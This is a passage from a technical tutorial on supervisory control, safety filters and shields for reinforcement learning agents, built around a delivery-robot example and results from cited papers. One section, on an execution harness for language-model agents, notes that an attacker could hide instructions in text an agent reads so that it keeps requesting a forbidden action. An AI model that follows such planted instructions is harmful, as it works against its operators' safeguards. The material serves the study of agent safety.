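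The learned return may be even lower. Suppose the robot has found the best policy under the safety-only supervisor but still chooses its route at random on one trip in ten. It then takes the long way on one trip in twenty, and its average return is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 6 = 8.85.

### How the losses depend on the rewards

The loss of 0.76 arises because the rewards make a fall no worse than waiting behind a door. If a fall instead carries a penalty P, taking the stairs is worth 7.6 − 0.05P, which is zero or less when P is at least 152. An unrestricted robot then gains nothing by taking the stairs, so the rule against falling causes no loss.

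A penalty of S for getting stuck changes the gap between 9 and 6, because the shortcut without the stairs is then worth 9 − 0.1S. At S = 30 this equals 6, the value of the long way, so the nonblocking supervisor gives up no more value than the safety-only one.

| Penalty for a fall | Penalty for getting stuck | Unrestricted return | Supervised return, safety only | Supervised return, nonblocking |
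|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.76 | 9 | 6 |
| 152 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 0 | 30 | 9.76 | 6 | 6 |
| 752 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the third row, the amount the robot gives up by obeying the rule against falling rises to 3.76. Getting stuck is penalized more heavily here, so an unrestricted robot has a stronger reason to take the stairs, and a fall penalty of 752 is needed to remove that reason. The supervisors are the same in every row.

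The loss increases as falls become rarer. If the robot falls on a fraction p of its climbs and a fall has no penalty, the loss from the rule is 0.1 × 8 × (1 − p).

| Chance of a fall on the stairs | Price of the rule | Fall penalty that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 152 |
| 1% | 0.792 | 792 |
| One in a million | just under 0.8 | about 8 million |

The supervisor blocks the stairs no matter how rare a fall is, so making the stairs safer only raises the value of the route it forbids. If a fall became impossible, the engineer could remove v from the model. The supervisor would then allow the stairs, and the loss would drop to zero.

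Similarly, when the door is more reliable, the agent gives up more return to guarantee that it can finish. If the door closes with probability q, the safety-only supervisor allows a return of 10(1 − q) by the shortcut, which is 4 − 10q more than the long way's 6. This difference is 3.9 when q is 0.01, 3 when q is 0.1, and zero when q is 0.4.

### When the safe and supervised returns are equal

For the delivery robot, the safe return and the supervised return under the safety-only supervisor are both 9. The two are equal whenever the supervisor is maximally permissive, enforces only safety and sees every event.

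To see why, suppose a policy that is certain never to break the rule sometimes chooses an event that the supervisor would block. The supervisor blocks an event only if it breaks the rule at once or if uncontrollable events alone could then lead to a violation. In the second case, a finite sequence of uncontrollable events leads to the violation, and each has a positive probability. The violation therefore has a positive probability too, which contradicts the assumption.

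So every safe policy uses only events the supervisor allows, and every policy under the supervisor is safe. The two returns are the best results from the same set of policies, so they are equal.

The argument fails if the supervisor blocks more than safety requires, as the nonblocking supervisor does. It can also fail if the agent sees more than the supervisor. In the earlier doorway example, a delivery robot with a camera could choose to deliver only when no other robot was parked there. A supervisor without a sensor has to block either parking or delivery altogether, so it rules out some safe policies.

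A coarse model can also create a gap. Suppose the robot never falls if it climbs slowly, but the model uses a single event, d, for both fast and slow climbing. Always climbing slowly would be safe and return 9.8, but the supervisor would still block d. The argument requires every uncontrollable event in the model to have positive probability no matter how the agent acts.

The rule must also forbid violations altogether. If it only requires them to be rare, two policies may each stay within the limit while a supervisor that allows both exceeds it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that maximal permissiveness and this kind of safety cannot be combined in general.

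### The theorem on safety filtering

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equality for systems that may have continuous states and actions, and adds a guarantee about training. The setting is an MDP with a set of failure states that the agent must avoid forever with probability 1. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system forever without failure. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω*. As in supervisory control, safety depends on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. For the delivery robot, Ω* is {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}, the set that the deletion algorithm keeps when only safety matters.

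A filter φ takes the current state s and the agent's proposed action a, and returns the action to execute. Oh et al. call it perfect if φ(s, a) is always safe and equals a whenever a is safe. Unlike a supervisor, the filter replaces unsafe actions, but both leave the agent the same set of executable actions.

The theorem has three parts, all for an agent that trains with the filter in place:

1. Every run stays in Ω*, whatever the learning algorithm does.
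2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If the learned policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy and filter together are within ε of the safe return.

The proof of the third part compares two equations. Let V(s) be the best return from state s in the filtered MDP. It satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)]

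where r is the reward and s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as a maximum over safe actions only, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal.

The theorem assumes that Ω* is nonempty and closed, that every training run starts in it, and that rewards are bounded. It also requires that a perfect filter exists and that the filter, the rewards and the transition probabilities do not change over time. So if the rule depends on history, the state s must include the supervisor's state. The convergence result also requires the algorithm to explore enough of the filtered MDP.

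Oh and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce long-run performance. This holds relative to the safe return, but an unrestricted agent may still earn more. The delivery robot, for example, loses 0.76 by giving up the stairs. The theorem also does not cover the loss of 3 under the nonblocking supervisor, because Ω* includes state 2, where the robot is safe but stuck.

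### The experiments with simulated cars

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a car drives to a fixed position without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible, again without crossing a wall. Each observation has 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to calculate Ω* exactly.

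The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, along with a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car comes to a stop without failing, because a stopped car stays safe in these tasks.

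The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task over five training runs with different random seeds. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either comparison method. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations but does not forbid them.

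In the Goal task, the agents with either filter reached about the same return as SAC, and CPO caught up after much longer training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter reached a clearly higher return than all the others.

This higher return must come from training, which was also much faster with this filter. The filter cannot have raised the best possible return. The filtered agent never broke the rule, so SAC could in principle have learned the same behaviour without a filter.

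The experiments do not measure how much return the agent loses by following the rule either. SAC had no filter, but a violation ended the episode, so the agent could earn no further reward. This strongly favored policies that avoid violations, so SAC's result is not an estimate of the unrestricted return.

The violation count covers only the training of the driving policy. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in simulation, compared with 100,000 steps for the driving policy in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task. This matters for a real robot if there is no simulator where the fallback policy can fail safely.

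### When the filter is imperfect

A filter may block safe actions or allow unsafe ones, and these errors affect the return in opposite ways. If the delivery robot's filter blocks the shortcut when only safety matters, the best return drops from 9 to 6. If it fails to block the stairs, the best return rises to 9.76 and the robot falls on one trip in 200. A higher return therefore does not show that a learned filter is better unless the number of violations is also known.

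A shield that is too strict can leave an agent with almost nothing to learn. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for a group of agents that must reach their destinations without colliding. The stricter shield limited movement so much that trained agents did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under the same shield. With the other shield, the best agents did not collide and still often reached their destinations.

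A filter may have to be strict at first because its designer knows little about the system. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from sampled transitions. For the transitions that matter to safety, they calculate a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and the shield guards against the worst case in that set. With more samples, the set shrinks, the shield permits more and the agent's return recovers.

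Their rule limits the probability of a violation and need not forbid violations altogether. The shield can still admit every safe policy, because the agent must choose, along with each action, how much of the permitted risk to leave for each possible next state. The action alone would not give the shield this information.

### Training with the supervisor or adding it later

Even with a perfect filter, the return an agent achieves after training depends on how the filter is included in training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the agent learns its effects from experience, or the last step of the policy. They prove that under mild assumptions the best achievable values are the same either way.

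When several unsafe actions have the same closest safe action, the agent receives the same reward for all of them and cannot tell which was nearly safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and found that it harmed training more when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With suitable corrections, putting the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of tasks. Masking also avoids action aliasing.

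If an engineer adds the supervisor only after training, the agent may lose much more. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty is 40 for getting stuck and 0 for a fall. Without a supervisor, the robot learns to enter the shortcut and rely on the stairs, which returns 9.76. If the engineer then blocks the stairs, the robot still enters the shortcut and its return drops to 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A robot trained under the same supervisor would have learned to take the long way, which returns 6.

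*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on this kind of loss. Let J(π) be the discounted return of the trained policy and J(π̃) its return after the filter is added. The bound is

J(π̃) ≥ J(π) − √2 γε√δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's average in the same state. The number δ is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much the filter changes the action probabilities.

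The bound can be very loose. Suppose the filter removes actions that the policy would choose 1% of the time and scales up the probabilities of the others. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is about 1,400ε. A more direct estimate is a loss of at most 0.02ε per step, or 2ε over the whole run after discounting. For γ below one half, the printed formula can be too small. At γ = 0 it gives a bound of zero, although changing an action can reduce the immediate reward.

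If the policy always chooses an action that the filter blocks, as the robot does with the stairs, the divergence is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

### Learning the unrestricted action values

A supervised agent cannot measure what it gives up by following the rule if it never tries the actions the rule forbids. Chen's agent, which keeps one estimate per cell, can still learn the action values of the unrestricted problem if it can take every action in every cell by some permitted route. Chen calls this condition coverage and defines it for any finite environment.

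Let L be the prefix-closed language of permitted action sequences and G the automaton of the environment. L covers G if, for every unmarked state s and every action a, L contains a string l that leads to s and also contains la. Chen proves that, under a supervisor that enforces exactly L, every state-action pair has a positive probability of being visited if and only if L covers G. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the unrestricted values only if it visits all these pairs repeatedly.

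The update must also match this aim, so its target must use the highest value among all actions in the next state, including those the supervisor would block there. The restricted maximum from the earlier Q-learning algorithm is right for an agent that will always obey the rule, but it would give the wrong values here.

Chen applies the condition to two rules on a 4 × 4 grid, where the agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right.

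| Rule | Does it cover the grid? | Actions the agent can never try |
|---|---|---|
| Never move right twice in a row | yes | none |
| Move right only straight after moving down | no | moving right from any cell in the top row |

Under the first rule, an agent that moves right from the start cannot immediately move right again. But it can reach the same cell by going down, right and up, and it can then move right again. A similar detour works for all the other cells. Under the second rule, the agent can never move right in the top row, because no downward move ends there.

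To check coverage, a program can build the product of the grid and the rule's automaton. For each cell, it collects the actions available in at least one product state containing that cell. The rule covers the grid if every cell's set contains all four actions.

Losing coverage does not always lower the return. Under the second rule, the agent can alternate down and right and reach the goal in six moves, which is the minimum even without a rule. It never learns the value of moving right in the top row, but it does not need those moves.

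Coverage does not guarantee that the return stays the same either. Suppose the goal were at the top right and the agent had to obey the first rule. The rule would still cover the grid, but the shortest permitted route would take five moves (right, down, right, up, right) instead of three. The agent could learn that moving right three times is best, but the supervisor would not let it take that route.

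Chen assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the supervisor can block every action. The coverage check also requires a known model of the environment. If some events are uncontrollable, the supervisor may have to block more than the rule forbids, so the engineer would need to check the coverage of the largest enforceable part of the specification instead.

The condition is most useful for rules about the order of actions. If an action is dangerous in a state regardless of how the agent got there, the supervisor blocks it on every visit and coverage fails. Coverage fails for the delivery robot because only one string leads to state 2, and the safety-only supervisor always blocks the stairs after it. The robot cannot learn from its supervised trips that the stairs would add 0.76 to its return, so the engineer has to work this out from a model or a simulation.

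### When refused actions cost time or money

An agent that knows the mask never wastes a step on a blocked action. Many agents built on large language models instead propose an action, receive an error if the supervisor refuses it, and then have to propose again. Each proposal requires another call to the model.

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (October 2026), Gu and Zhu show that under these conditions the maximally permissive supervisor can hinder an agent arbitrarily more than a stricter one. In their example, the agent can go directly to its goal or enter a room first. From the room, it can exit to the goal or cause a fault, which the rule forbids. The supervisor can block any of these actions.

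At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability a and going directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes the fault with probability b and the exit with probability 1 − b. After a refusal, it draws a new proposal from the same probabilities.

The maximally permissive supervisor allows the agent into the room and refuses only the fault. The first call always succeeds. If the agent enters the room, it then needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average before it proposes the exit. The expected total is

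1 + a/(1 − b)

The stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room. The agent then needs an average of

1/(1 − a)

calls before it proposes going directly to the goal. The stricter supervisor therefore needs fewer calls whenever b is greater than a.

| Probability of proposing the room (a) | Probability of proposing the fault (b) | Expected calls, maximally permissive | Expected calls, stricter |
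|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 51 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 |

As b approaches 1, the number of calls under the maximally permissive supervisor grows without limit, while the number under the stricter one stays the same. Gu and Zhu suggest that b could be this high if an attacker hides an instruction in the text the agent reads, causing the agent to keep requesting the fault.

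Capping the number of calls limits resource use, but the agent may run out of calls before it finishes. With a = 0.5, b = 0.99 and a cap of ten calls, this happens about 46% of the time under the maximally permissive supervisor and about 0.1% of the time under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu also prove which supervisor needs the fewest calls for given proposal probabilities. It starts from the maximally permissive supervisor and refuses any action that would raise the expected number of calls left to finish. In the example, it keeps the agent out of the room exactly when b is greater than a. Wrong estimates of a and b cannot make this supervisor unsafe, because it permits only actions that the maximally permissive supervisor permits, but they can make the agent need many more calls. If the engineer estimates the probabilities in the second row of the table but the third row is correct, the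 agent needs 100 calls instead of 2.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that a more permissive supervisor never lowers the best possible return. An agent that chose well would reach the goal in one call under either supervisor. The extra calls come from an agent that keeps making poor proposals and learns nothing from refusals. A real language model might change its proposal after an error, keep repeating it or give up. Gu and Zhu also assume that the agent cannot see which actions are permitted. Showing it a list of them could save calls, but an attacker who controls what the agent reads could then learn the list too.

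## Winning back lost behaviour: more control, accepted risk or a different specification

The supervisor has to keep the delivery robot out of the shortcut because the specification forbids both falling and getting stuck. No supervisor can stop the door from closing or the robot from falling on the stairs, and a robot behind the closed door can finish only by taking the stairs. Changing any one of these facts would reopen the shortcut. When sup C(K) is empty or too restrictive, the engineer can therefore give the supervisor more control over the system or require less of the supervisor.

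If the program records why it deletes each state, the deletion algorithm helps to show where a change would work. For the robot, the fall causes the algorithm to delete state 3, then state 2, then state 1. Preventing any one of these deletions also prevents those that follow it.

### Adding a step that the supervisor can block

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu apply the calculation to an AI agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets human approval and starts a rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze.

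Once a rollout has started, the deployment infrastructure completes it without further action by the agent. If an incident occurs before the rollout completes, the release goes live during the freeze. The supervisor can block neither the incident nor the completion, so to be safe it has to block the start of every rollout, even if it is allowed to leave tasks unfinished.

Gu and Zhu solve this by splitting the rollout into two phases. The first phase only puts the release in a staging area, where its completion does no harm. A "publish" step then makes the release live, and the supervisor can block that step until the freeze ends. In the new model, the algorithm deletes only two of the 32 states, both of them forbidden.

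The one-phase design can also appear to work if the engineer labels the completion of a rollout as controllable. With that label, the calculation returned a supervisor that allowed deployments but relied on stopping rollouts, which nobody can do.

Publishing must also take effect at once. If it took an hour, an incident could occur in that time and the original problem would return. The supervisor must detect a freeze before it allows the next action, for example by querying the incident system.

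Giving the supervisor a step it can block restores safety, but the system may still need a way to finish afterwards. In one variant of the model, the supervisor could stop a rollout, but a freeze never ended. The supervisor still allowed no deployments, because a release caught by a freeze could never have finished.

The delivery robot has this second problem. The supervisor can already block the stairs after the door closes, but then the robot cannot finish. Suppose the engineer adds a controllable event r that lets the robot back out of the shortcut, from state 2 to state 0. The specification now allows any number of failed attempts, aur, before a delivery. The algorithm still deletes X and state 3, but it keeps state 2, because the robot can now use r to back out and take the long way. The supervisor then blocks only the stairs. With the rewards used earlier, a robot that takes the long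 way after backing out has an expected return of 9.6, compared with 6 for always taking the long way.

This kind of change leaves the specification intact. It requires more equipment, more time or an extra step in the process, so it works best while engineers can still alter the design.

### Letting the supervisor force events

Some systems can act quickly enough to preempt an uncontrollable event. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, by Reniers and Cai, adds a set Σf of forcible events, which the supervisor can make happen before any other event does. A forcible event may be controllable or uncontrollable. A pedestrian can hurry across the street or decide not to cross, so crossing is both forcible and controllable. An air traffic controller can make a plane land soon but cannot keep it in the air forever, so landing is forcible and uncontrollable.

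A language F ⊆ Lm(G) is forcibly controllable if at least one of these conditions holds for every string s in F̄:

- Every uncontrollable event that the plant allows after s leads to another string in F̄.
- Some forcible event leads from s to a string in F̄, and no event outside Σf does.

The last part of the second condition is necessary because forcing an event excludes all others. The supervisor cannot force a delivery and also leave the robot free to do something else.

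For nonempty F, Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor with forcing can produce exactly F if and only if F is forcibly controllable. They also prove that unions preserve this property, so every specification has a largest forcibly controllable part. If an uncontrollable event leads from s to a string outside the union, it also leads outside every member that has s as a prefix, so each of those members must satisfy the second condition at s. None of them continues s with an event outside Σf, so the union doesn't either.

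For the delivery robot, the result depends on where the supervisor can force the delivery c. If it can force delivery only in some places, the model needs separate event names for the different deliveries, but the table uses c for all of them.

| Where the supervisor can force a delivery | Largest enforceable part of K | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | {bc} | blocks the shortcut |
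| in the shortcut, before the door closes | {ac, bc} | forces c after a |
| on the stairs, before the robot falls | {ac, audc, bc} | forces c after aud |
| in both places | {ac, audc, bc} | forces c after aud |

Forcing delivery on the stairs is enough to restore the whole specification. If the door closes, the robot can take the stairs, and the supervisor makes it deliver before it can fall.

However, the most permissive supervisor may no longer allow the highest return. In the last row, it lets the door close on one trip in ten, so the best expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. A stricter supervisor that forces every delivery in the shortcut would raise the return to 10. This is possible because forcing can prevent unlucky events that the agent could not avoid by itself, such as the door closing, whereas a stricter supervisor without forcing can only take choices away from the agent.

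The deletion algorithm needs one change. When an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a deleted one, the algorithm checks for a forcible event that leads to a remaining state. If there is one, it keeps the state but removes all transitions that the supervisor cannot force. It records the states it keeps this way, because a later round may delete every state that forcing could reach from one of them, and then that state must be deleted too. The running time bound stays quadratic in the number of states.

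Reniers and Cai test the method on a factory line where one machine fills a one-place buffer and a second machine empties it. An ordinary supervisor keeps the first machine idle while the buffer is full, because nothing can stop that machine from finishing a part once it starts. If the supervisor can force the second machine to start, the first may start while the buffer is full as long as the second is idle, because the supervisor can make the second empty the buffer in time. If the supervisor can also force the second machine to finish, the first may start even while the second is busy.

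Calling an event forcible assumes that the supervisor can make it happen before the event it must preempt, and this cannot be checked from the model. If the robot needs ten seconds to deliver but the door closes in two, the supervisor's guarantee is false. When in doubt, it is safer to leave an event out of Σf, just as it is safer to label an event uncontrollable when the supervisor may not be able to block it.

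The supervisor may also list several forcible events without choosing among them. Reniers and Cai note that if it has to choose one, there is generally no most permissive supervisor. When some events are hidden, forcing an event may prevent a violation after one string but cause a violation after another that looks the same to the supervisor. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* addresses this with an extra condition called forcing consistency.

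### Accepting a stated probability of violation

Sometimes no change to the equipment can rule out a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone sharing airspace with aircraft that may behave very erratically. If a small risk is acceptable, a probabilistic shield can allow actions that a supervisor would have to block.

The risk limit usually covers a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk will almost certainly lead to a failure if the system takes it often enough. A delivery robot that takes the stairs whenever the door closes falls on 0.5% of its trips. Over 1,000 independent trips, the chance of at least one fall is more than 99%.

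In the review's main example, the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1. The agent can choose between action A and a riskier action B, and any policy that takes B at most once stays within the limit. The designer has to decide whether the shield should allow B after the first step. The review considers three designs:

- **Allow B if the agent can still recover.** The shield permits B whenever the agent could meet the limit by choosing only A from then on.
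- **Allow B only if the agent has not taken it before.** The review associates this design with permissive policies, which may leave several actions open but meet the limit however the agent chooses among them.
- **Never allow B.** This works in the example, but in other systems it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though a safe policy exists.

The review focuses on allowing recoverable actions, much as a supervisor does, but includes the caveat that this can break the overall limit on risk. Suppose action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and action A never does. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could still switch to A. An agent that takes B four times then reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

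This happens because the shield counts only future risk. Each time the agent takes B and survives, the shield resets the agent's risk allowance to the full 0.1. An ordinary supervisor does not have this problem, because every step it permits adds zero risk.

Permissive policies stay within the limit, but according to the review they are conservative and hard to compute. They may rule out an action because of a risk that the agent took earlier and survived.

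Checking actions one at a time can also be too strict. Suppose the delivery robot may fall on at most 1% of its trips. If it takes the stairs whenever the door closes, it falls on 0.5% of trips, which meets the limit. But once the robot is at the stairs, the chance of a fall is 5%, so a shield with a 1% threshold blocks it from taking the stairs.

Tracking the remaining risk as part of the state corrects both errors. The robot starts with an allowance of 1%. It needs none of this if the door stays open, so it can assign the full 1% to the one trip in ten when the door closes. Its allowance at the stairs is then 10%, which covers the 5% risk. In the four-step example, the first B would use up the whole allowance.

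*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses an enlarged set of states and actions, which may slow learning. It proves that an agent trained with its shield stays within the limit and can earn close to the best reward, provided the engineer knows the transition probabilities that matter to safety. *ProSh* (2025) tracks risk without a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned backup critic, and its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

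A simpler shield needs a rule for states where no action meets the threshold. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield permits an action if the best continuation stays safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is close to that of the safest one. The agent therefore always has a permitted action, but its total risk has no fixed limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* presents other constructions that guarantee such a limit but give up some permissiveness.

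Accepting a small risk can make a large difference. The review describes a simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings. At each step, there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes it off course. The drone's shields limit the risk over 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%.

| Shield | Path the drone learned |
|---|---|
| none | the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings |
| 3% or 5% risk | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
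| no risk | all the way around the building |

The agent learned faster and earned more reward with either of the shields that allowed some risk than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

Accepting risk makes sense when rare violations are tolerable and the engineer has good estimates of the probabilities. The shield can fail if an event is more likely than in its model.

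### Allowing the least excess

A designer may prefer to keep every behaviour in K and tolerate the additional strings that no supervisor can prevent. Lafortune and Chen studied this approach in *The infimal closed controllable superlanguage and its application in supervisory control*. For a nonempty K ⊆ L(G), the smallest closed controllable superlanguage, written inf C(K), is the intersection of all prefix-closed controllable languages that contain K and lie inside L(G). L(G) is one such language, and intersection preserves prefix-closure and controllability, so inf C(K) exists.

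Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Infimal Observable Superlanguages*, recalls their formula, which amounts to

inf C(K) = K̄Σu* ∩ L(G)

The formula appends every string of uncontrollable events to every prefix of K, then keeps the strings that the plant can produce. The result contains K because the appended string may be empty. Every string in the result is needed, because a supervisor that allows a prefix of K must also allow any uncontrollable events that follow. The calculation takes linear time for finite automata.

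For the delivery robot, K̄ = {ε, a, b, ac, au, bc, aud, audc}. The only uncontrollable events that can follow these strings are u after a and v after aud. Since au is already in K̄, the formula adds only audv, which is the fall. The result is all of L(G), so the supervisor blocks nothing.

The same thing happens with any hard safety limit that is not controllable, because every string the formula adds is outside K̄ and so violates the limit. The method therefore suits rules that express a preference. Suppose the designer would like the robot to avoid closed doors and writes K = {ac, bc}. The formula adds only au to the prefix closure. The robot may sometimes end up behind a closed door, but the supervisor still keeps it off the stairs.

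A designer who has both a hard limit and a preference can combine the largest sublanguage with the smallest superlanguage. Lima (2002), in *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, describes a problem with a tolerated language Ltol, which the system must never leave, and a desired language Ldes. The supervisor should allow as much of Ldes as it can without leaving Ltol, and as little else as possible. For prefix-closed languages, the solution is

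inf C(sup C(Ltol) ∩ Ldes)

Suppose the robot must never fall, so Ltol = K̄, and the designer wants quick deliveries through the shortcut, so Ldes = {ε, a, ac}. All of Ldes is in sup C(Ltol). The outer operation adds au because the door may close, which gives {ε, a, ac, au}. It cannot add a fall, because sup C(Ltol) is controllable and contains everything the operation adds.

This approach also gives a unique answer when some events are hidden, although a largest observable sublanguage may not exist. Masopust shows that the automaton for the smallest observable superlanguage may need exponentially many states. This superlanguage is no safer for hard limits either, since in the earlier doorway example it adds hc, the collision between the two robots.

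### Dropping the requirement to finish

If stopping midway is acceptable, the designer can use the safety-only result, sup C(K̄), instead of sup C(K). The delivery robot may then take the shortcut and wait if the door closes.

Kaymakci, Gören and Kurtulan (2005), in *Improving the Behaviour of Supervisor Under Blocking*, say blocking may be acceptable in two situations. The first is when people can easily detect and resolve it, and the second is when completing a task matters more than avoiding a possible block. The first situation includes a robot that calls a caretaker to open the door, but not one that may stop where nobody can reach it.

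Allowing more tasks often creates more places where the system can get stuck. Chen and Lafortune (1991), in *Dealing with blocking in supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, describe the tasks allowed and the blocking as two conflicting measures of a supervisor's performance. Kaymakci and colleagues combine them into a single score, where lower is better, by giving each string a weight. The score is the total weight of the strings after which the system can no longer finish, plus the total weight of the acceptable tasks that the supervisor rules out.

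| Supervisor | Strings that leave the robot stuck | Acceptable tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| nonblocking | none | ac, audc |
| safety only | au | audc |

Both supervisors rule out audc, so its weight does not affect the comparison. The safety-only supervisor is better exactly when getting stuck (au) has a lower weight than losing the quick delivery (ac). The weights do not automatically account for how often the door closes, so comparing expected returns is more informative if the engineer knows the probabilities.

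Dropping the requirement everywhere may permit more than the designer intended. In a larger system, dropping it so that a robot can wait behind a door might also let the robot stop on a railway crossing. The designer can instead mark only the states where stopping is acceptable and add to K the strings that end in those states. The requirement then stays in force everywhere else.

### Choosing a change

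The choice depends mainly on whether the rule is a hard limit and whether the engineer can still change the equipment.

| Situation | Change | What the robot may then do | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can still alter the equipment or process | Add a step that the supervisor can block, or a way out | Use the shortcut and back out if the door closes | Money, time or simplicity |
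| The system can reliably act before the danger does | Let the supervisor force events | Use the shortcut and the stairs, if the supervisor can force delivery before a fall | Some of the agent's choices |
| A rare violation is tolerable and its probability is known | Use a probabilistic shield that tracks the remaining risk | Use the shortcut and the stairs, with a fall on 0.5% of trips | Certainty that no violation will occur |
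| The rule is a preference | Use the smallest closed controllable superlanguage | Anything, including fall, so this is unsuitable for the robot's K | The rule, wherever no supervisor can enforce it |
| Stopping midway is acceptable | Drop the nonblocking requirement, or mark the states where stopping is acceptable | Use the shortcut and wait if the door closes | The assurance that finishing stays possible |
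| None of these applies | Keep sup C(K), or do not run the system if it is empty | Take the long way | The lost behaviour |
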